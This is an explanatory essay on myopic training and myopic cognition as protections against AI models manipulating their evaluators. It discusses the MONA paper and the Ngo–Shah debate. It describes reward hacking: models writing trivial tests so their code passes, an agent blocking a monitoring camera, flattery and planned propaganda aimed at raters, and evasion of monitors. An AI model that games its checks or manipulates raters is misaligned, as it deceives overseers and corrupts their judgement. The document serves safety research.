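# Myopic training and myopic cognition as protection against manipulating evaluators

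## Two meanings of short-sightedness in a trained model

Developers often train AI models on ratings. The model produces an answer, an evaluator (a person or a program) scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. Because the score reflects the evaluator's judgement of the answer, a model can raise it either by giving a better answer or by manipulating the evaluator.

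AI safety researchers have proposed two safeguards against manipulation of the evaluator, both called myopia, or short-sightedness. Myopic training reinforces each answer according to its own score, with no credit for later scores. A trained model has myopic cognition if it does not choose its answers for the sake of their later consequences. The shared name has caused a fair amount of misunderstanding. Researchers disagree about how much manipulation either safeguard prevents and whether myopic training tends to produce myopic cognition.

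Suppose an assistant writes one research report a week for a charitable foundation, on questions such as which malaria programmes deserve a grant. A human evaluator, or rater, reads each report and scores it from 0 to 10.

### From a mark to an update

The assistant is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that determine how likely it is to write any given text in any given situation. This mapping from situations to behaviour is the model's policy. After the rater has marked a report, the training algorithm works out which small change to each number would have made that report more likely. It makes those changes if the mark was good and the opposite changes if it was poor. The mark doesn't include any information about which features of the report were good, so if the report had careful sourcing and a confident tone, and the rater cared only about the sourcing, a single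 update after a good mark still strengthens both.

An output is the unit that receives one score, here a single report. The nearest term in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, is the step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a form of myopic training, treats a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the policy could react to. An episode is a run of steps, say ten weekly reports, that the algorithm treats as one attempt before starting afresh. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count within the episode. The algorithm multiplies a reward one step away by γ, one two steps away by γ², and so on.

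With rₜ for the reward on the current output, the ordinary objective and the myopic one look like this:

- Ordinary: maximise the expected value of rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … to the end of the episode.
- Myopic: maximise the expected value of rₜ.

Setting γ to zero turns the ordinary objective into the myopic one. Cutting the horizon to a single step does the same.

Some invented marks illustrate the difference. Suppose the assistant can write two honest reports that earn 7 each. Or it can pad the first report with praise for a worthless measure of programme quality that favours the second report's conclusions. The padding lowers the first mark to 6, but the rater adopts the measure and gives the second report 9. At γ = 0.9 the honest pair earns a discounted total of 7 + 0.9 × 7 = 13.3 and the padded pair earns 6 + 0.9 × 9 = 14.1, so ordinary training reinforces the padding if the assistant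 ever tries it. At γ = 0 only the first mark counts, and training discourages the padding because 6 is less than 7. Padding earns more whenever γ is above 0.5. If three later reports gain two points each, rather than just one report, that threshold falls to about 0.34, so in longer episodes padding earns more even under heavy discounting.

A myopic objective does not limit what the rater may consider when scoring. She may score a report by how useful she expects it to be over the coming year. A score based on a rater's forecast of how useful an action will be is called approval. Training on approval is still myopic, because the forecast is complete when she gives the score, and next month's scores do not affect this month's update.

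### What training rewards and what the model pursues

The two objectives describe what the training algorithm pushes towards, but not what happens inside the assistant when it writes. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), an essay by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and a co-author, therefore uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the model and "utility" for what the model is internally trying to maximise.

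The distinction comes from Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward*, which illustrates it with humans. Evolution optimised people for replication, but people pursue goals of their own. A policy that training selected for high reward may likewise have goals that are only indirectly linked to that reward.

An assistant that averages 8 out of 10 might be trying to produce accurate reports, to please the rater, to raise the number in the records, or to steer the foundation's money towards one particular programme. As long as these aims lead to the same reports, the marks don't show which one the assistant has. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* offers a behavioural test for one of these aims. A "reward optimizer", in Turner's sense, reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. The assistant would qualify if it reliably preferred a 10 in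 the records for a report that does not exist to an accurate report that nobody will mark. It could qualify without explicitly representing reward, because the test concerns only its choices.

Myopic training, in which only an output's own score reinforces that output, belongs on the reward side of this divide. Anyone who can read the training code can check whether it holds. Myopic cognition belongs on the utility side. A model has it if it doesn't choose outputs for the sake of their later consequences, and the training code can't show whether that is true of the model.

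Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, yet produce coherent paragraphs. Similarly, an agent with myopic training can have a policy that works over a longer span, which is a reason to distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition. The example is weaker than it may look, because a coherent paragraph shows that behaviour can be consistent over many steps, but not that the model picks early words for the sake of later ones.

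### Two senses of myopic cognition

Myopic cognition has no agreed definition. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "myopia" to mean only the cognition. It says that myopic training might produce this cognition without guaranteeing it, and that it is unclear exactly what the cognition consists of. There are at least two ideas of what it is.

A model has time-limited myopia, the more literal kind, if it cares about nothing that happens after the evaluator scores the current output. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point of reward in the present episode but takes away 10 in the next. If the agent's utility is its reward, a time-limited myopic agent should press the button, and an agent that counts later episodes should refrain. The essay treats refraining as an analogue of deception, since a deceptive model also gives up reward now to get more later.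 The ordinary training objective already stops at the end of the episode, before the loss, so the button tests for foresight that even ordinary training does not formally require.

Channel-limited myopia means ignoring one route of influence, whatever the time span. The idea goes back to *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019), which describes three names for what seemed to be one cluster of phenomena. Hubinger called it "myopia", a colleague called it "stop-gradients", and Demski called it "directionality". In each case, an agent optimises through one channel but not another.

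A forecaster, for example, is supposed to change a forecast that disagrees with the facts. Someone who predicts bank failures could also become more accurate by announcing that a healthy bank is about to fail and so starting a run on it, but a good forecaster does not count that as being right. "Stop-gradient" describes the same restriction in terms of training. The training algorithm uses the gradient to work out how to change each number in the model, and stopping the gradient along one route means that effects which travel by that route never shape the model.

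The rater's mind is the channel that the foundation's assistant would have to leave alone. It would choose sentences for what they convey about malaria programmes, without considering how they affect the rater's standards. This distinction is hard to draw, because a report has to change something in the reader's mind to be useful. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes the same problem with approval, since a person has to learn about an action to approve it, and anything they learn changes their mental state.

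Demski labelled the essay as very rough intuitions, and commenters soon distinguished the notions it had grouped together. Wei Dai described a system that learns from labelled examples and has come to aim for a low value in the memory cell that holds its error. Such a system might output a string that exploits a flaw in the computer and overwrites the cell. It gives up nothing now for a later gain, so it can be perfectly short-sighted in time while still optimising through the channel it was supposed to ignore. Demski agreed, and concluded that the notions are not equivalent and that myopia may be the weaker condition.

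The assistant could also have one kind of myopia without the other. It could be time-limited and still flatter the rater in the current report. It could also be channel-limited and plan its reports months ahead, doing the groundwork on mosquito resistance first because four later reports will need it, without ever weighing any effect on the rater's judgement. *Open Problems with Myopia* also mentions decision-theoretic myopia, which concerns whether an agent strikes implicit bargains with copies of itself at other times. A time-limited agent can lack this third kind of myopia.

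### Manipulation within one output and across several

Farquhar and colleagues use a standard definition of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Manipulating an evaluator is one kind of reward hacking. A model manipulates its rater when it raises a score by changing how she judges, in a way that does not reflect the quality of the work and that she would object to if she saw it. This definition does not require intent, so an assistant that has drifted into flattery because flattery scored well is manipulating its rater even without a plan to.

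In single-output persuasion, an output raises its own score by influencing the evaluator's judgement. For example, an assistant can get a higher score for a report by opening with agreement with a view the rater is known to hold, or by using confident prose to hide a weak estimate. Sycophancy in chatbots, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the everyday form.

Multi-output manipulation uses one output to prepare a higher undeserved score for a later one. The padded report with the worthless measure is an example. The general definition of multi-step reward hacking in *MONA* helps to set the boundary, because it requires at least two steps that were jointly necessary for the overall return and individually insufficient. Praise for the measure costs a point by itself, and the second report earns its 9 only because the rater has already accepted the measure.

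Whether persuasion counts as single-output depends on how much text receives one score. Suppose the rater stopped scoring weekly reports and gave one score to a ten-chapter volume. A first chapter that makes her more receptive to the ninth would then be single-output persuasion, although the assistant might have written exactly the same words in a weekly report. Designers who rely on myopic training therefore have to choose the size of an output carefully, because a large one can hide a lot of preparation.

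### Training and cognition in combination

A model can have myopic training without myopic cognition, and vice versa. The table shows how the assistant might behave in each case, using the time-limited sense of myopic cognition.

| | Myopic cognition | No myopic cognition |
|---|---|---|
| **Myopic training** | The assistant writes each report for that report's mark. It may flatter or overstate within the report. It does not give up marks now to prepare the rater for later reports. | The assistant earns good marks report by report while keeping later ones in view. It may slip in the worthless measure where that costs no marks, or begin to do so once training is over. |
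| **Ordinary training** | The assistant attends only to the current mark when it writes. It may still repeat habits, such as praise for the worthless measure, that training reinforced because they paid off later. | The assistant accepts a 6 this week because it expects the rater to adopt the measure and to give 9s afterwards. |

Single-output persuasion is possible in all four cells. The invented marks don't show a gap in the cell for myopic training without myopic cognition. Myopic training discourages the padding because it lowers this week's mark by a point. If the assistant can promote the measure while keeping this week's mark at 7, the myopic objective gives the honest and manipulative reports the same score, and the assistant's own goals can determine which one it writes.

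Under ordinary training with myopic cognition, the manipulation happens without anyone planning it. The training can credit the first report with the second report's mark, and so produce a manipulative habit that takes no foresight to carry out. Myopic cognition therefore doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour over time, even though the assistant's reasoning never extends past the current report.

### World time and agent time

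Richard Ngo, who published a critique of myopic training in 2020, distinguished between agent time, measured in the agent's own moves, and world time, measured in events in the outside world. The choice between them changes which training schemes count as myopic, and Ngo's definition uses world time.

His example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Each debater makes a series of arguments and receives its reward at the end. This is myopic in world time, because the reward does not depend on the arguments' effects on the wider environment, but not in agent time, because the reward reinforces an opening argument partly for helping the closing one.

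The foundation's assistant works in a similar way if it runs forty searches and writes three drafts before it hands in a report. One mark then reinforces all of that work. The training is myopic in world time as long as the mark comes before anyone acts on the report, and the searches, drafts and final text form one output. Under *MONA*'s definition, each set of search results would end a step, since the assistant can react to it. A designer who wanted myopia at the level of these steps would have to score every search separately.

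The same holds for debate. If the judge gives one verdict on the whole exchange, an opening argument that primes the judge to accept a falsehood at the end is single-output persuasion, no matter how many turns separate the two.

### Chronology

- **2014.** Paul Christiano proposes approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length, instead of pursuing an outcome by whatever means work.
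- **2019.** Demski publishes *Partial Agency*, the first in a sequence of posts, and asks why learning processes so often produce systems that optimise through some channels and not others.
- **2020.** Ngo publishes *Arguments against myopic training*, which questions whether the training brings any safety benefit that would justify its cost.
- **2021.** *Open Problems with Myopia* turns to the cognition and collects cases in which a time-limited myopic agent might still behave as if it cared about the future.
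- **2025.** Farquhar and colleagues test myopic training with approval in three small environments, two of them with language models. Filan (2025), in an interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, describes the method as optimising actions myopically against a human's sense of whether they are generally good.

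## The case that scoring each output separately removes an incentive to manipulate

Myopic training gives an assistant no credit for making the rater more lenient toward a later report. But if the rater scores only what each report achieves by itself, the assistant also gets no credit for honest groundwork and might never learn to start a long project. Defenders of myopic training therefore usually combine it with approval, so that the rater considers a report's likely future effects when scoring it.

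### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur that estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent might take an action that would horrify Hugh if it achieved the agent's goal, but Arthur has no reason to take such an action, however effective it would be.

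Hugh's task is also easier than judging outcomes. Christiano argued that an evaluator who scored outcomes directly would, in principle, have to assess the entire future. Approval-based training can start with a modest evaluator and a modest agent. Developers can then strengthen both together, provided that the early evaluators recognise and approve of improvements.

Christiano admits that the proposal has a drawback. An optimal agent may make decisions whose consequences Hugh would welcome but can't anticipate. In chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh rates highest, which is not always the winning move.

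Christiano defines Arthur by how Arthur chooses actions, so strictly speaking the proposal concerns cognition. Training a model on approval, one action at a time, is meant to produce a model that behaves like Arthur, but it could fail.

### Small errors in approval and small errors in reward

Rohin Shah, later senior author on *MONA*, made the main safety argument for approval in reply to Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training*. He argued that evaluators will make mistakes under any scheme, but that a small error in a reward function can give an agent an incentive to do something catastrophic, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to. He conceded that approval makes the human do predictive work that ordinary training leaves to the agent, and that myopic training probably doesn't produce myopic cognition.

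An agent rewarded for outcomes can learn any sequence of actions that earns a high total reward, and the highest totals may come from actions that the reward function scores wrongly. Most simple reward functions also make it worthwhile to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any goal. Approval-based training instead reinforces an action only if a human thinks it is a good idea, so she would have to endorse the steps of a catastrophic plan as the agent took them.

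Shah's example was a well-known failure in a boat-racing game, where an agent learned to collect points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. A human approving each manoeuvre would not have approved the circling, but a human handing out the rewards personally might have stopped it too. Shah largely accepted this, and argued instead that people are better at giving approval than reward.

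Newer agents fail in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on a small text version of a boat race. The agent is supposed to complete laps, but it earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. Their observed reward rose to about 22, while a hidden score for real progress ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. The models had shown no such gap before this training.

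Çağatan and Zhao did not test approval, so their result supports only the half of Shah's argument that concerns reward. It also helps show that, in this example, human judgement would do more than myopia to prevent the failure. A shorter horizon gives the agent no particular reason to prefer the lap, since the single tile gives reward as promptly as any other. The loop would end if a human saw the boat turn back and marked that move down.

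Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the agent earns a point for each berry, it acquires instrumental subgoals. If a supervisor instead approves of each action to the extent that she expects it to lead to more berries, the agent still learns to do whatever leads to more berries, and acquires the same subgoals. Ngo granted that many approval functions are safe, but saw no benefit in that if none of the safe ones specify behaviour that anyone wants.

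Shah replied that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. He expected Ngo to object that the supervisor could do the same with rewards, and again answered that people are better at giving approval than rewards.

Ngo and Shah eventually agreed that they differed roughly over whether people can give approval without estimating consequences. Ngo thought they mostly can't when the agent is capable of novel strategies. The evaluator would have to predict each action's outcome and judge how good it is, so she might as well wait and look at the outcome. Shah thought that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five, and he doubted that they reach this view by forecasting. He was also assuming an evaluator more capable than the agent,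 perhaps with help from other AI systems. Ngo had been considering capable evaluators too, and left the matter open until he had thought more about how that help would work.

Turner was optimistic for a different reason. An agent trained on reward pursues one total, but approval consists of many local judgements, which would all have to combine to produce a dangerous policy. Turner thought this could happen but wasn't convinced that it would. Ngo argued that the judgements are far from independent because the same person applies the same standard to every action.

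Who is right seems to depend on the kind of error the rater makes. If the foundation's rater sometimes approves a weak section because she is tired, her mistakes will favour different things, and it is hard to see how they could add up to a plan against her. But if she consistently believes that a worthless measure of programme quality is a good one, she will approve every step that promotes it, and Turner's many judgements will all repeat the same mistake.

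### How MONA combines the two

Farquhar and colleagues turned these ideas into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Each step earns an immediate reward, rᴵ, for what it achieves at once, and an approval reward, rᴬ, for how much the evaluator thinks it improves the prospects of the rest of the task. In a situation s, training pushes the model towards the action a that maximises

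rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

and rewards from later steps do not enter the sum.

A made-up example shows how this treats honest groundwork. Suppose a routine report on malaria grants scores 7 for its immediate value and gets no extra points because it doesn't help later work. A background study of mosquito resistance scores only 5 for its immediate value, but the rater can see that four later reports will need it and adds 3. The study's total is 8, so training reinforces it. Padding a report with praise for the worthless measure scores 6, and gets no extra points if the rater sees no future use for it.

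In this example the rater doesn't need to recognise the padding as manipulation, as long as she sees no special reason to reward it. Lindner told Filan that the early steps of a reward hack tend to look strange for the task, so an evaluator who doesn't understand them will probably score them a little lower than ordinary work. Monitoring, by contrast, works only if she can tell that something is wrong.

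The approval score must not depend on what the action actually causes, or later rewards would affect training through that score. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result of letting a fixed model finish the task, reward hacking returned. They consider it safest for the evaluator to ask whether the step would help if she had to complete the task herself, though this limits the agent to plans she could carry out. They expect it will often be better for her to predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues the task. That is easier for her, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one.

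MONA resembles process supervision, in which evaluators score the individual steps of a task as well as the result. Lindner said that some people used that term for exactly what MONA does, but that developers who use it now typically reward each step and still train the model to maximise the sum of the rewards. That training can still reward an early step for setting up a later one.

### The theorem on control incentives

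The paper states the safety claim formally with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, and utility nodes stand for the quantities the agent is maximising. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could get more utility by setting that variable directly. In a diagram with a single decision, this incentive exists exactly when some path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node.

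Theorem 3.1 applies this test to the moment when the agent takes action aᵢ. Here sᵢ is the state that the action directly affects.

- Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a control incentive on sᵢ and every later state, and on the current reward and every later one.
- Under MONA, it has a control incentive on sᵢ and on the two rewards for the current step, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, and on nothing after that.

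The proof depends on whether a path leads from an action through later states to a utility node. In the ordinary diagram, every reward is a utility node, and for any later reward rⱼ there is a path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ. The MONA diagram keeps the arrows between states, since this week's report still affects next week's world. But next week's rewards are not utility nodes for this week's decision, and no path leads from them to one, so the agent can influence the later states but gains nothing by doing so.

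The rater's standards next week belong to a later state, so the training objective gives the foundation's assistant no incentive to shift them. But her reaction to the current report is part of rᵢᴬ, so the assistant still has an incentive to manipulate that reaction. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of making a rater think that an action will lead to good results.

The proof is a few lines long because the diagram already contains most of the conclusion. It covers only what the training objective rewards, not other goals that a trained model might have. It also doesn't rule out accidental reward hacking. If the set-up for a hack happens to score well for an unrelated reason, myopic training will reinforce it, and the model may later be able to carry out the hack. The paper argues that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than optimising for one, but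 does not prove that such accidents are rare.

### A model that writes its own tests

In two of their three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used language models and gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards. The methods differed in whether the reward for the second step counted towards the first.

In the test-driven development task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, receives a programming problem and writes ten tests. A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests for validity and correctness but is not told to check how much of the problem they cover. Gemini then writes a program, and its main reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, with a small penalty for long code. The score for the tests counts only a tenth as much as the score for the program, so under ordinary training Gemini can increase its total reward by writing somewhat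 worse tests if they are easier to pass.

The training set had 649 problems and the evaluation set had 500. Each problem had ten to twenty reliable tests that the model never saw. Each method ran with ten random seeds. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to be a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for improvement during training.

Both agents wrote poor code at first and began to improve after about 300 to 400 training steps. After about 500, the ordinary agent was hacking its reward heavily. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected answer, and a program that returned whatever list it received. Later in training it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the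 list. It scored lower on the reward that both agents were trained on, but higher on the reliable tests.

Filan asked why the model trained with MONA didn't also write trivial tests. Such tests are the shortest and simplest to write, and they are correct, so an evaluator who scores only correctness should give them full marks. Lindner thought that even if trivial tests scored as well as others, the model would tend not to start out writing them, and nothing in training would push it towards them. He also suspected that the scoring model gave slightly higher marks to comprehensive tests, although its instructions didn't mention comprehensiveness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

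How far the result generalises depends partly on whether preparing a hack lowers the current score. Myopic training discourages the preparation if it lowers the score even slightly. Otherwise, the outcome depends on what the model was already inclined to do, as Filan pointed out. Lindner defended the imperfect scorer as a fair stand-in for a person, who can't measure the coverage of a set of tests but would find ten identical ones odd. That seems reasonable for identical tests, but it is less clear for a skilled manipulator whose groundwork looks like good work.

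The loan task had the same two-step structure and used five seeds per method. The model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone, and it was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a miss, the best possible average without nationality was therefore 0.4. The MONA agent reached about that level, and the ordinary agent exceeded it. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

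A further experiment, in an appendix to the paper, was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes explored this collusion but never settled on it, so there was no stable reward hack for MONA to prevent.

### Blocking the camera

The third main experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a simple simulated world, usually a four-by-four grid, to study longer plans. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move, for at most 50 moves. The designers want it to push in only one box. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

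Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which training counts rewards, from 1 to 50. For approval, they used the future reward that a well-behaved policy, which pushes in a single box, would earn on average from each position. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because the well-behaved policy would not take advantage of it. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step gave the intended behaviour. Longer horizons made blocking the camera more common, and it appeared at shorter horizons from positions where it took fewer moves. In a variant where blocking the view took up to three boxes, training stayed safe at longer horizons.

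They then added random noise to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, because it had to make up for poor guidance with its own planning, but there was still a range of horizons at which it succeeded without blocking the camera. Lindner described this range to Filan as something like 5 to 15 steps. It narrowed as the noise increased. At high noise levels, the agent therefore needs a horizon longer than the single step that defines MONA.

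This is the closest the paper comes to testing Shah's claim about small errors, but it tests an easy version. Filan objected that people's mistakes have structure, so adding random numbers to a correct judgement doesn't imitate them. Lindner agreed that random noise is fairly benign and that a systematic bias could do more damage, especially if it happened to favour the early steps of a reward hack. He expected such biases to be uncommon but called this an open question.

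A training method can avoid a hack because it doesn't reward the hack, or merely because the model never tries it. To test which explanation applies to MONA, another experiment used it to train a neural network that already always blocked the camera. The network unlearned the trick and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a fresh network needed to learn the task. This suggests that MONA works by removing the incentive to block the camera, rather than because the model happens not to discover the hack.

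No human scored anything in these experiments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploits of the evaluator, such as manipulating a judge, from exploits of the environment, such as rewriting tests or using camera tricks. By that distinction, the programming and camera tasks are closer to tampering with instruments than to persuading a person. Lindner argues for a wider lesson because failures that look different can have the same incentive structure, in which an early step is rewarded only through a later one. The padded report has that structure too, but these experiments can't show whether a human rater would mark the padding down.

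### How much to score at once

MONA does not specify how large a step should be. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn in a conversation, but evaluators may miss a hack inside a unit that is too long. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest unit they can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm. That might be a long stretch of work for a weak agent, but the limit could be tight for a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows what it is. Lindner suggested working out what harm a model could do on each timescale and testing how well evaluators judge work of each length. For example, developers might stop an agent after an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

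Designers can also keep the steps short and lengthen the horizon, as the camera experiment did. Training then gives full weight to immediate rewards over a fixed number of steps, ignores rewards after that, and relies on approval for everything beyond the cut-off. A discount factor would instead reduce the weight of later rewards gradually.

A longer horizon usually means a more capable agent and more scope for hacking, but there are exceptions. The paper's counterexample has two paths, with rewards that Lindner recalled as roughly +1, −10, +100 on the first and −1, +10, −100 on the second. An agent that counts only one step takes the first path, which is better overall. An agent that counts two steps takes the second, because its rewards add up to 9 rather than −9. An agent that counts all three takes the first, which is worth 91 against −91. Lindner said that because of cases like this,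 the team found no assumptions it was happy with that would yield a strong general guarantee.

### What the designers do not claim

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does nothing about reward hacking within a single step, and they give sycophancy as an example. Single-step reward hacking also occurred in their programming task, where the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the stored answer. They consider such hacks easier to detect than multi-step ones, and describe this as a pragmatic argument.

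MONA removes a reason for multi-step hacking that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, but it doesn't determine everything the trained model pursues. If developers have given the model a character of its own by other means, it might still pursue hacks that MONA training never encouraged.

Myopic training also reduces performance. Ngo gave the example of an agent that sends an email. Ordinary training can give no reward at first and then a high or low reward when the reply arrives, whereas myopic training has to score the email immediately. Shah answered such objections by saying that someone has to predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action. He did not want to leave that prediction to an agent that couldn't be trusted to judge which outcomes are good.

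How much performance MONA gives up depends on the evaluator. The paper proves that if approval exactly matched the prospects of the best possible policy, MONA would find that policy. If approval matches the prospects of a human expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and so at least as well as a perfect imitator. Ordinary training can do better when the reward is right. The paper's example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that surprised top players and turned out to be brilliant. An agent that needed human approval would probably not have learned it.

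Filan, who follows computer Go, wasn't sure the move was a good example, because Lee thought about it for a long time rather than dismissing it, and commentators seemed to grasp some of the point once they had seen it. Filan proposed training a Go program with a strong amateur's evaluations as approval, to see how far past the amateur it could get. Lindner liked the idea, and expected myopic training to reach well beyond human level in some fields, because he often recognises excellent research proposals that he could not have come up with himself.

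The paper recommends against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. Those systems did limited damage when they hacked their rewards, and developers could mostly notice and fix the problem, so it advises more monitoring first. It expects this to stop working as models become more capable, because a model given ordinary training against a monitor may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria. The paper suggests considering MONA earlier where developers can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

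Lindner was somewhat more hopeful in 2025, and thought it plausible that MONA would improve the performance of near-term systems whose rewards are badly specified. He also said that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is more or less MONA already, since developers typically optimise one response at a time. MONA would change the training of agents that work through many steps, but he still wanted to see realistic demonstrations with such agents. The team had begun with more complex coding and multi-agent tasks, but the language models available at the time didn't explore sensible strategies often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

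## The case that separate scoring leaves manipulation in place

Training on approval relies on the evaluator, rather than the training algorithm, to look ahead. In 2020, five years before the MONA experiments, Ngo argued that this leaves the incentive to manipulate roughly unchanged, because an evaluator who looks ahead well enough to train a capable model will reward much the same behaviour as ordinary training would. His case is partly mathematical, but it depends mostly on an argument about how evaluators make forecasts.

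### Turning approval into reward

The mathematics uses the Q-function, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. For any situation and action, the optimal Q-function gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In chess, the only reward might be a point for winning, but a move in the middle of the game still has a Q-value, which depends on how likely the agent is to win after playing it. An agent that knew this function could pick the move with the highest value each turn, without looking ahead, and play as well as one that had planned the game to its end.

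A myopic objective can reproduce far-sighted behaviour. Suppose designers train one agent on a reward in the ordinary way and train another myopically, using the optimal Q-values of that reward as its approval signal. The same choices score best for both agents, and planning ahead helps both find them.

Ngo showed that the argument also works in reverse. Let M(s,a) be the approval that an evaluator gives to action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. An optimal Q-value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next situation. Putting M in place of the Q-function and solving for the reward gives

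R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ · max M(s′,a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. This works for any M, so every approval function is the optimal Q-function of some reward function. For every myopic training scheme, there is an ordinary one with the same best behaviour.

For example, suppose the foundation's assistant has two reports left to write and γ is 0.9. The rater would give a plain first report an approval of 5 and the best possible final report after it a 4. A slanted first report would get a 7, and the best possible final report after it would get a 6. Nothing follows the final report, so its converted reward equals its approval.

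| First report | Approval | Best approval for the final report | Converted reward | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 4 | 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4 | 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5 |
| Slanted | 7 | 6 | 7 − 0.9 × 6 = 1.6 | 1.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 7 |

Myopic training on approval favours the slanted report because it scores 7 and the alternative scores 5. Ordinary training on the converted rewards also favours it, because the totals are the same. If the rater overrates slanted reports, both schemes reproduce her mistake.

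This is consistent with the earlier example of the padded report, where ordinary training reinforced the padding and myopic training didn't, because both schemes there used the same marks. Ngo's formula instead converts the marks, subtracting the discounted second mark from the first. The honest first report, with a mark of 7 and another 7 to follow, gets a converted reward of 7 − 0.9 × 7 = 0.7. The padded one, with a 6 and then a 9, gets 6 − 0.9 × 9 = −2.1. Adding back the discounted second marks gives totals of 7 and 6, so ordinary training on the converted rewards rejects the padding too.

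Shah accepted the conversion, at least for small sets of actions, but saw no reason to use it, because approval already identifies which actions deserve credit and the conversion makes the agent work that out again. Ngo agreed that myopic training would do better than ordinary training on rewards merely converted from approval. But he thought ordinary training could do better if evaluators used later rewards to correct their early judgements, for instance after seeing how an audience reacted to a speech.

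One commenter objected that the equivalence would hold even if an evaluator gave every action a random approval score, because the formula would still produce a matching reward function. Most reward functions make it worthwhile to seek power, but there is no reason to expect an agent that follows random scores to do so. The existence of a matching reward function is therefore little evidence of how dangerous an agent is. The commenter thought that any argument about approval should depend on how evaluators decide what to approve, which is the subject of the second part of Ngo's case.

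### Scores that the agent can change

The equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the training setup. Suppose the assistant discovered that on certain days it could write a 10 into the records itself. Ordinary training would teach it to bring about such days. Myopic training would teach it to write the 10 on those days, but would not systematically teach it to bring them about.

Ngo doubted that this advantage would matter much in practice. With even basic precautions, the training code is hard to find and alter, so an agent is very unlikely to do it by trying things at random. An agent that did tamper with the code would probably have understood what it was doing and already wanted to do it. Designers would need to prevent that intention, and Ngo did not expect myopic training to help much. He called the whole line of thought very speculative.

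Manipulating a person doesn't require the same skill. There are presumably many ways to sway a rater, and an agent under ordinary training that sways one even slightly will get slightly more reward, which reinforces the behaviour. Ngo found this argument for myopic training somewhat persuasive, but he leaned towards thinking that the problem is just as bad for myopically trained agents, provided they are about as capable as ordinarily trained ones.

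### Persuasion inside a forecast

Ngo's example is a model that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time and receives a score for each. By assumption, no single paragraph can manipulate anyone. The argument has four steps:

1. The model plans a novel that is good as a whole but contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda.
2. The evaluator reads the first paragraph. To judge how much it contributes to a bestseller, she predicts the paragraphs that will follow, including the propaganda.
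3. The propaganda in her own prediction sways her, and she gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score.
4. Training reinforces the process that produced the paragraph, which was a plan to manipulate her.

No later score influences the update, so the training is fully myopic. The example is also compatible with MONA's theorem, under which the agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval. Ngo adds that a model might influence that approval through text it hasn't written yet. *Non-myopia stories* lists his point under implicitly non-myopic objective functions.

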